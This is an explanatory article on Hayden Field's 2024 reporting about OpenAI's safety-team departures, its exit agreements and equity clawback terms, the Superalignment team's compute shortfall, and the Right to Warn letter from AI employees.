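# Hayden Field's reporting on OpenAI safety departures, exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

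## Hayden Field, OpenAI and the background to 2024

Hayden Field is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence. In 2024 she was the AI reporter at CNBC, the US business news channel, and wrote repeatedly about OpenAI. The San Francisco company makes the chatbot ChatGPT and aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. Several leaders of OpenAI's safety work left that year. In May the press revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which asked AI companies to let staff take their concerns to the public. Field covered these events, usually as one of several reporters on the same story.

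She came to AI from general technology and business reporting. According to an older biography on Authory, a portfolio site for writers, she worked for *Entrepreneur* magazine and the technology news site Protocol, and completed an AI reporting fellowship with the National Press Foundation. The Org's *Hayden Field*, a career profile, dates her start at the newsletter publisher Morning Brew to August 2020 and at CNBC to April 2023. HR Brew's *Hayden Field* lists her Morning Brew job as senior reporter for its technology title, Tech Brew. In June 2025 she joined The Verge, another technology news site, as senior AI reporter, and she still held that post when the business journalists' association SABEW listed her in its 2026 conference programme. Roush (2025), in *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter*, highlighted a story from her CNBC years about OpenAI employees who were worried about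 donating their equity. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements similarly concerned how much control a company keeps over equity its staff have already earned.

### The 2024 stories and their evidence

The table lists CNBC's main 2024 stories on OpenAI's safety staff and on the terms that bound people who left. Members of Congress credited two of them to Field in the footnotes of a letter they sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 8 August 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). The others are listed here under CNBC's name alone. The first story is about a nondisparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company.

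| Date | Subject | Credit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May | OpenAI releases former staff from nondisparagement clauses | Field | Internal memo; company statement to CNBC |
| 29 May | Former director Helen Toner on why the board removed Altman | Field | Public podcast interview |
| 4 June | The Right to Warn letter | CNBC | The public letter |
| June | Current and former staff get equal access to share sales | CNBC | What OpenAI told its employees |
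| 23 July | Aleksander Madry leaves his post as a safety executive | CNBC | People familiar with the situation; company clarification |
| October | OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team | CNBC | Public post by the team's departing head |

A "person familiar with the matter" is a source whom the reporter knows but does not name. Such people can reveal a decision before the company announces it, and a simple mistake is less likely when two or more of them agree. But readers cannot judge how close these sources were to the decision or whether they have a grievance, so they are more reliable about events than about motives. Shacknews' *OpenAI removes Aleksander Madry from safety executive role* attributed CNBC's July story to such sources. The move itself is not in doubt, because Altman posted about Madry's new research project the same day. It is less clear whether Madry was demoted. OpenAI's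 spokesperson told Reuters (2024) that he would take on a bigger role in the research organisation, but a company would probably say the same after a demotion.

A memo that a reporter has seen is stronger evidence, since it shows the company's wording on a given day. There is little reason to doubt the memo behind Field's story of 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described a message to former employees that its own reporters had reviewed that day, and OpenAI gave CNBC a statement to the same effect, which Quartz quoted. In the message, OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". The memo proves that OpenAI gave this assurance, but confirming that it had not canceled any units would require the company's equity records, and the rest is a promise about the future.

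Anyone can check a public post and hold its named author accountable, but public posts leave out the views of people who stay silent. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduced a May 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that he had signed a nondisparagement agreement a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". While agreements like his were in force, the number of public critics was a poor guide to the number of worried insiders.

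Company statements have the opposite bias. They are on the record, so critics can hold the company to them later, but the company chooses what goes in. When OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which had advised it on how to handle increasingly powerful AI, it gave no reasons, according to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*. The public instead had a warning from the team's departing head, Miles Brundage, on the newsletter site Substack.

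Field broke less of this news than the table may suggest. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the exit agreement and wrote that she had read it, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. Field reported the company's retreat less than a week later, and Bloomberg also reported it. Toner had already told her story on a podcast. Madry's reassignment was an exclusive for Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, so CNBC's separate sources are best read as confirmation. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credited Wired and other outlets with first confirming the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people.

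Two stories are more likely to be CNBC scoops because other newsrooms relied on it for them. Fortune (2024) was still citing CNBC's June report on the share-sale rules in December, and heise online relied on CNBC for the end of the AGI Readiness team. Confirming another outlet's story is also valuable, because a second newsroom with its own sources or its own copy of a document protects readers against the first one's mistakes. OpenAI's statement of 23 May is on record partly because CNBC obtained it.

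### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a commercial company underneath the nonprofit, in which Microsoft took a minority stake, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. This unusual structure was meant to keep investors from controlling OpenAI. The directors' job was to serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The bylaws let a majority of them remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. By October 2023, this small board controlled a company worth about $80 billion.

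OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Their task was to work out how people could keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the work and aimed to solve the problem within four years (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). The pledge mattered because experiments on large models need many specialised chips, which an AI company's product teams also want.

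The promise was also vague, because OpenAI never set out how to calculate the 20%, according to a person familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). Suppose the company's computing power in July 2023 came to 100 units a year. If the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, the team would get 20 units a year and 80 in all. If it meant 5% a year, the team would get 20 in all. The same source described a third possibility, in which the team would get 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. In that case the team might have received as little as 3 units after three years, compared with 60 under the first interpretation, and OpenAI could still have said it was keeping its promise.

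Four months after the team's founding, Sutskever and three other directors removed Altman. The other three were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They said publicly on 17 November 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* repeated the phrase six months later. By 20 November, 745 of some 770 employees had sided with Altman by signing a letter that threatened to resign unless the board stepped down. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

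Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November, and of the four directors who had voted against him only D'Angelo kept his seat. The signatures on the staff letter are weaker evidence of trust in Altman than they appear, because employees held equity and his removal had endangered a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. In March 2024 an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale found that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published no written report of the inquiry.

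Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, gave her version of events on *The TED AI Show* on 28 May 2024, and Field reported it for CNBC the next day. Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. By her account, Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. She rejected the popular theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors.

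Toner's account calls for some caution because she was on the losing side of the dispute and gave it in a podcast interview, without supporting documents. OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment. But Toner was describing a conclusion that four directors had reached together, and The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other material for the board, alleging a pattern of lying by Altman. That makes it hard to dismiss her account as something she put together afterwards, although it leaves open whether the directors judged Altman fairly. The members of Congress who wrote to Altman in August took Toner's words from Field's story, as their letter on the U.S. Senate site shows.

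### What a leaver could lose

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's value. OpenAI gave employees units that carry a share of future profits but no vote. Employees usually earn equity in instalments over several years, and each instalment "vests" once they have worked long enough for it. They would normally keep vested equity after leaving. In an equity clawback, the company cancels it or takes it back.

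Two kinds of contract term can limit what former employees say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose the company's non-public information. A nondisparagement clause forbids them to criticize the company, even when the criticism is true and uses only public facts. Suppose a former researcher wants to write that her old employer neglects safety. She would break the confidentiality agreement if she published an internal figure for the computing power her team received. The nondisparagement clause would forbid the article even if she left that figure out and relied on newspaper reports.

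The third document is the general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company, such as those over unpaid wages or discrimination. Employers commonly offer severance pay in return for a signature, so a person who refuses to sign forgoes that extra pay. In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI's general release also contained the nondisparagement clause, and that employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

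A hypothetical engineer joins an AI company and receives 4,000 units that vest over four years, 1,000 a year. She leaves after three years, when each unit is worth $500. Under ordinary terms, she loses the 1,000 unvested units, worth $500,000, and keeps 3,000 units worth $1.5 million. But if the company may cancel vested units unless she signs a general release with a nondisparagement clause, refusing to sign would cost her the $1.5 million, which is five years' pay on a salary of $300,000. Signing lets her keep the units, but if the company may also cancel them for a breach, she risks losing the same sum whenever she criticises it in public.

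OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could turn equity into cash mainly through tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. If the company keeps an engineer with 3,000 units out of those sales, she still owns the units but may be unable to sell any of them. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees had found it harder than current staff to take part in earlier offerings, and that those who had gone to competitors faced penalties. CNBC's June report on equal access to the sales is therefore relevant to the stories about exit agreements.

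## May 2024: safety leaders leave and the exit agreements become public

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He also praised Altman and the other leaders, and said that his next project was personally meaningful. Hetzner (2024) took the statement as a sign that Sutskever was not leaving over safety. Jakub Pachocki, another OpenAI researcher, succeeded him as chief scientist. Leike announced his own departure with the words "I resigned" and at first gave no reason.

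Sutskever's praise is weak evidence of what he thought. Piper later wrote that he had a mutual nondisparagement agreement with OpenAI, in which each side promised not to criticise the other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced her comment in *OpenAI #8*. Sutskever had also been away for months by then, according to people familiar with the Superalignment team cited by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said that he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely.

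Other safety researchers had already left. William Saunders of the Superalignment team resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, Mowshowitz counted seven departures of safety researchers within six months, including Sutskever and Leike. Not all seven worked on the Superalignment team, which Leike had put at about 20 people half a year earlier, so the team lost a smaller share than seven out of 20.

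### Leike's reasons and the end of the team

Leike explained his departure on Friday 17 May in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, their effects on society and their alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Instead, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

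Sigal Samuel of Vox, in an article that Mowshowitz quoted at length, cited anonymous sources who said that safety-minded employees had gradually stopped believing Altman and the company. Leike's posts, which did not mention Altman, support a narrower explanation, that OpenAI turned towards products and his team lost the competition for resources. Both may be true, since a broken promise of resources would also damage trust. Lawfare pointed out that the directors who removed Altman in November had also complained that they could not rely on him to be candid about safety.

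Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, replied together on X. They thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". They described an approach based on rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theories about controlling future models towards testing the ones OpenAI was developing.

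One argument for that shift is that developers can measure how an existing model behaves, while a theory about a machine nobody has built may prove irrelevant. But testing today's models more thoroughly does not solve the problem the Superalignment team worked on. Models are usually trained to behave well using people's ratings of their answers. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the team, said its goal was to find a successor to this method, because people cannot evaluate the output of a machine far more capable than they are. Altman and Brockman also did not answer Leike's complaint about computing power.

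After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, confirmed this in *Openness on OpenAI*. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over from Leike, according to the AI news site The Decoder. OpenAI no longer had a separate group that had been publicly promised a fifth of its computing power, but it did not announce an end to alignment research.

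### The promised computing power

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn published his findings on that claim in Fortune. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI held in July 2023. The company reviewed its computing budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but the sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

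The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people controlling machines smarter than themselves. According to one source, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

None of Kahn's sources disputed that the team was short of computing power, but they disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost the influence of Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to argue for its budget. That would make the shortage partly a consequence of the boardroom fight. Another source said that the team had been short from the start. If so, OpenAI was failing to deliver the computing power even while Sutskever was on good terms with Altman.

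OpenAI's pledge set no schedule, so in early May 2024 the company could still have denied breaking it by saying that most of the computing power would come later. That defence became much weaker once the team no longer existed, although OpenAI could in principle have spent the same amount on similar research elsewhere.

A commenter whom Mowshowitz quoted noticed that the promise was also smaller than it sounds. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and none that it acquired afterwards. If the company had 100 units then and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 1,600 units after four years, and the promised 20 would be 1.25% of the total.

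According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources said two years earlier, although some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

### What leavers had to sign

Piper's first article on the exit agreements, "ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't", also appeared on 17 May. In a passage that the newsletter NextDraft reproduced in *STFU About OpenAI*, she wrote that people were speculating about the resignations because no former employees were talking, and that they were silent because of the exit agreement. Her second article, published on 22 May, drew on leaked company documents. In its opening, which AllSides reposted as *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), she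 described the threat to vested equity as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

OpenAI's separation letter told departing employees to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units", meaning equity they had already earned, according to a blog post by Hasnain that quotes Piper's second article. In addition to the waiver of the right to sue that a reader would reasonably expect, the release forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage that Willison copied.

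In two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Sixty days would have been enough time to find a lawyer. OpenAI resisted when at least two people asked for more time. It told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity", according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024).

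One former employee rejected the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead said it could prevent him from selling it, which was nearly as serious for someone who needed the money.

Because of the secrecy term, people who had signed could not tell job applicants about the arrangement or explain why they were silent. The requirement caused confusion even after OpenAI backed down. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email releasing him from his nondisparagement clause but hesitated to mention it publicly because he had also promised not to reveal that the clause existed. He wrote to OpenAI's personnel department and got permission.

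Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him shortly before equity worth almost $1 million was due to vest, and offered it to him if he signed the exit documents. He refused. A company can legitimately pay for a promise of silence, and this offer was closer to that because he did not yet own the equity. Employees with vested units received nothing new for signing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

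Beth Barnes, a former employee who signed one of the agreements, later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. But this would not have helped much at the time, because a departing employee had a week to decide whether to risk a large, certain equity holding on the outcome of a lawsuit.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

Altman responded on X on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called himself "genuinely embarrassed" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said OpenAI was already correcting the paperwork and that former employees worried about what they had signed could contact him.

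Four days later, Piper published documents that bore the signatures of Altman and other executives.

| Signed by | Document | Relevant term |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Incorporation documents of the company holding OpenAI's equity, 10 April 2023 | Broad power to claw back former employees' equity or block its sale |
| Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Separation letter | Leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
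| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The release itself | Lifelong ban on criticism and ban on revealing the agreement |

Altman's signature proves that he approved documents giving the company these powers, 13 months before he denied knowing. It does not prove that he read the relevant passages, because chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers, or that he knew how his staff were using the powers against people who left. Gizmodo therefore went a little too far when it wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. His denial was also vague. If "this" meant the existence of the clawback power, he had approved it and should have known. If he meant the threats to individual leavers, the incorporation documents are only weak evidence that he knew.

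Kwon's position is harder to defend, since the letter he signed stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. In an internal message leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay "is on me". By his account, OpenAI knew about the problem around late April, several weeks before it wrote to former employees.

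Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

### The release of 23 May

The following day, OpenAI removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released most former employees from the clauses they had signed. It announced the changes in the memo that Field reported for CNBC and in the message to former employees that Bloomberg reviewed. Its assurance about vested units applied whether or not a person had signed an exit agreement. Kwon apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us".

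The release did not cover mutual nondisparagement agreements. OpenAI had some reason for this exception, because freeing only the former employee would have left the company unable to answer criticism. But it could have offered to end both promises. Senior people are more likely to have the bargaining power to get a mutual agreement, so the exception probably kept some of the best-informed critics quiet. Piper named Sutskever as one of the people the exception covered.

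Not everyone received the same wording. Schlatter's email said that OpenAI was "releasing" him from the clause, but Saunders quoted emails saying only that the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention it could later change. Barnes also noted that her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which left the legal status of an informal email unclear. The weaker wording did little to reassure Mowshowitz. Piper was more confident, because about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier all told her that OpenAI had released them, and she saw nothing they had in common that would explain special treatment. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but could obtain a release by asking.

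The message left confidentiality agreements in place. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the general release but still could not speak freely, because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined. Barnes thought such terms prevented more criticism than nondisparagement clauses did, since they covered anything a person had observed inside the company. This restriction was central to the Right to Warn letter in June.

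OpenAI's promise not to cancel units also left open whether their owners could sell them. In late May a former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He had not received an answer when Field wrote about his questions in June. She reported that in at least two offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million.

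Field also quoted a company document that allowed OpenAI to buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". This alarmed former employees because they had had to report a fair market value of $0 to the IRS each time they received units. They asked whether OpenAI could take back their equity without paying. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or required anyone to sell at $0, which did not rule out doing so later.

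OpenAI's claim about its past conduct may well be true, and even Kokotajlo's case does not clearly contradict it. He expected to lose equity that made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. But he resigned in April, so a 60-day period starting then could not have ended before 31 May. On 23 May, OpenAI promised to leave vested units alone.

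A threat can work even if no one carries it out. If the engineer with $1.5 million in vested units believes there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel them, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $150,000, and she gains no money by keeping her right to criticise. If nearly everyone in her position signs and stays quiet, the company has no reason to cancel anything. Piper reported that most former employees did give in, so the threat may have worked very well even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units.

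Barnes said that she had never worried about financial penalties and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought that signing had probably still affected her, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept agreements. But the people who told Kahn about the missing computing power insisted on anonymity because, they said, they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. His article came out three days after Altman had written that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop".

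## June 2024: the Right to Warn letter and the companies' answers

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's release memo, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They addressed it to every company building advanced AI and asked for more than OpenAI had just conceded, because OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were still in force.

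CNBC covered the letter the same day. The New York Times, in a report that the NZ Herald republished, wrote that the exits of Sutskever and Leike in May had spurred former colleagues to speak out, although neither man signed the letter. A *PBS NewsHour* segment by Bennett and Hudgins linked the letter to the end of the Superalignment team that month.

Field's June story on OpenAI equity, which Mowshowitz quoted, cited internal messages that CNBC had seen. In them, an employee who had just resigned told colleagues that the clawback terms had shocked and angered him. After hearing the leaders' explanations, he wrote, "my trust in them has been completely broken". He asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop AGI responsibly when Altman had failed at the far simpler task of not threatening people who left.

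### Who signed

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI. Four still worked there and signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo. Of the seven who had left, two were anonymous and five signed openly: Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signatories were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

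Press counts of the signatories varied. AFP's *OpenAI insiders blast lack of AI transparency* (2024) gave 16, apparently by including the endorsers. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024) listed Anthropic among the signatories' employers, but the only named signatory with a link to Anthropic was Nanda, who had previously worked there.

Four people were about half a percent of the roughly 770 whom OpenAI had employed the previous November, so the letter doesn't show how common such worries were. Nanda signed even though he said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer. He did so because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to make clear that the appeal was not only about OpenAI.

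### The argument

The signatories began with the risks of AI, which they believed ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to people losing control of AI systems, possibly causing human extinction. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could reduce these risks, and noted that the companies acknowledged them. Their argument was about who would find out if a company handled the risks badly.

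An AI company knows more than outsiders about what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and how likely different harms are. Customers see a chatbot's answers but not its pre-release test results or how long the testers had. The company also has a financial reason to avoid effective oversight, since a bad test result can delay a product. The signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome this incentive. The obvious example of such a structure is OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had lost its fight with Altman the previous November.

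The signatories said AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They argued that, without effective government oversight, this left employees among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public.

But confidentiality agreements meant that staff could take their concerns only to the company that might be causing the problem. They did not expect much help from the law either. Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients, and the wrongdoing usually has to be illegal. A researcher who reports that her company cut its safety tests from ten weeks to one may be reporting something lawful, if no statute requires the tests.

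This legal premise is the most open to challenge. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn said in Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) that about 45 US states, including California, recognise "public policy" exceptions that can protect people who report lawful but dangerous conduct to the authorities. Such an exception typically lets employees sue if their firing went against an important public interest. Kohn thought a valid concern about a catastrophe should qualify.

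If he is right, the signatories overstated the gap in the law. But the researcher would probably have to lose her job first and then persuade a court that her concern was valid, so the exception gives her little certainty when she is deciding whether to speak. It would also help her less if she went to a newspaper instead of an authority. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group for free. He agreed with the signatories that traditional protections typically applied to reports of illegal activity.

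The Institute for Law & AI later quoted the signatories on unregulated risks when it explained the case for a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cited the letter when discussing whistleblower protection, but deliberately did not address how such protection would interact with nondisclosure agreements, which was one of the main questions for people who had signed broad confidentiality terms.

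### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. The first was that a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording covers more than equity clawbacks. A company would also be hindering a vested benefit if it let a critic keep her units but excluded her from every tender offer.

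Next, a company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to report to its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Staff would need some way to verify that nobody could trace a report to them, because a company can easily call a reporting form anonymous while its computers record who opened it.

The third principle was a culture of open criticism, in which employees would be able to raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators or independent experts, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. For example, a researcher could write that her employer was neglecting safety but could not publish the design of its model.

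Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. They argued that staff should remain free to go to the public until such a process existed.

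Suppose a company's rules require ten weeks of tests to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A tester learns that managers have allowed one week and plan to release the model in a month. Her only proof is a confidential schedule.

If the company has no adequate anonymous channel, she may go straight to the public, and the company must not fire or sue her for it. She should still reveal no more than necessary. She publishes the schedule because it supports her warning, but withholds the test questions because they might help somebody build the weapon.

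If there is an adequate channel, she has to use it first. If the board responds by restoring the ten weeks, the process has worked, and the company could treat a later leak as an ordinary breach of confidentiality. If the board ignores her report until the release date, the process has failed and she may publish.

The letter is less clear about what happens if the board asks outside experts, they conclude that one week was enough, and the employee still disagrees. It does not define failure or specify who decides whether a channel is adequate. She has to stay silent if a process fails only when nobody examines the concern. But if it fails whenever she still believes there is a danger, she may publish, and the channel hardly restrains her. Much of the dispute about the letter was over this ambiguity.

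### How the companies answered

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told The New York Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. She agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said OpenAI would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She added that employees could express concerns in several ways, including through an anonymous integrity hotline.

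OpenAI's statement to Axios, in *OpenAI insiders' call*, also mentioned a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* reports that the board had formed the committee about a week earlier to advise it on the risks of powerful AI.

The other companies said less. A Google spokesman declined to comment to The New York Times, and DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios. Neither Google nor Anthropic immediately replied to The Washington Post. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, wrote in an online discussion of the letter that her company had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy, but that was not an official answer. Microsoft responded only to an allegation about one of its products.

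None of these replies accepted or rejected the four principles. The table compares the principles with what OpenAI had in place in June 2024, including the changes it made in May.

| Request | What OpenAI could point to | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risks and no interference with vested equity | Release of most former staff from nondisparagement clauses; promise not to cancel vested units | Release from mutual agreements; a binding promise of access to share sales |
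| Verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Integrity hotline; committee led partly by board members | A stated route to regulators or independent experts; proof of anonymity |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public, trade secrets excepted | Statement that rigorous debate is crucial | Explicit permission for staff to speak about what they knew from work |
| No retaliation for disclosing confidential information as a last resort | No commitment | The whole protection |

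OpenAI had done much of what the letter asked on nondisparagement, mostly before the letter appeared. The hotline partially answered the request for an anonymous channel. The committee was a weaker answer, because its job was to advise the board and its members included safety leaders whom an employee might want to complain about. OpenAI's appeal to its record did not address the signatories' complaint that outsiders could not check such claims.

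Two former OpenAI employees had already raised concerns within the company. Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but changed little. Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that he wrote a memo about OpenAI's weak protection against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said that HR formally warned him for sharing it, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

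He said the supposed leak was a set of safety ideas that he had sent to outside researchers after removing the confidential details. This is only his account, although more than a week after he gave it, Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for contacting the directors who were supposed to oversee it, and a hotline that protected his identity might have saved his job.

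### Warnings without a named danger

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details. The only specific allegation it found in the press coverage came from Kokotajlo. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from the deployment safety board, which the two companies had set up to review new models. He said the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release.

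Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this and said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Altman did not mention it at a board meeting. McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally afterwards. Hilton said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

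Kokotajlo was therefore right about what Microsoft had denied. The episode supports the signatories' premise that AI companies hold information the public lacks, because in June 2024 the public could not tell which account was true. It does not prove that the test hurt anyone.

Platformer suggested that the signatories gave little detail because their agreements with their employers forbade them to say more. This is plausible, but people with nothing alarming to reveal could give the same explanation, so the signatories' silence is not evidence of danger. Later reporting is more informative. According to a report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI compressed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week despite complaints from employees. The employees expected the model to pass, but were dismayed that the company was treating its new testing rules as an afterthought.

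Hilton had described almost exactly this risk when he explained why he signed. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for serious dangers, well drafted and thorough. But he feared that commercial pressure would leave the testers too little time, and that an employee who noticed a broken commitment would have nobody to tell except the company. The GPT-4o case is a good example of the problem the letter was meant to address. The public had been relying on a promise it could not check, even though the model was not dangerous as far as anyone knew.

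Some readers distrusted the former employees, several of whom had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios about AI. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. But the case for disclosure does not depend on his figures, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would still have good reason to want to know whether a company had cut short its tests.

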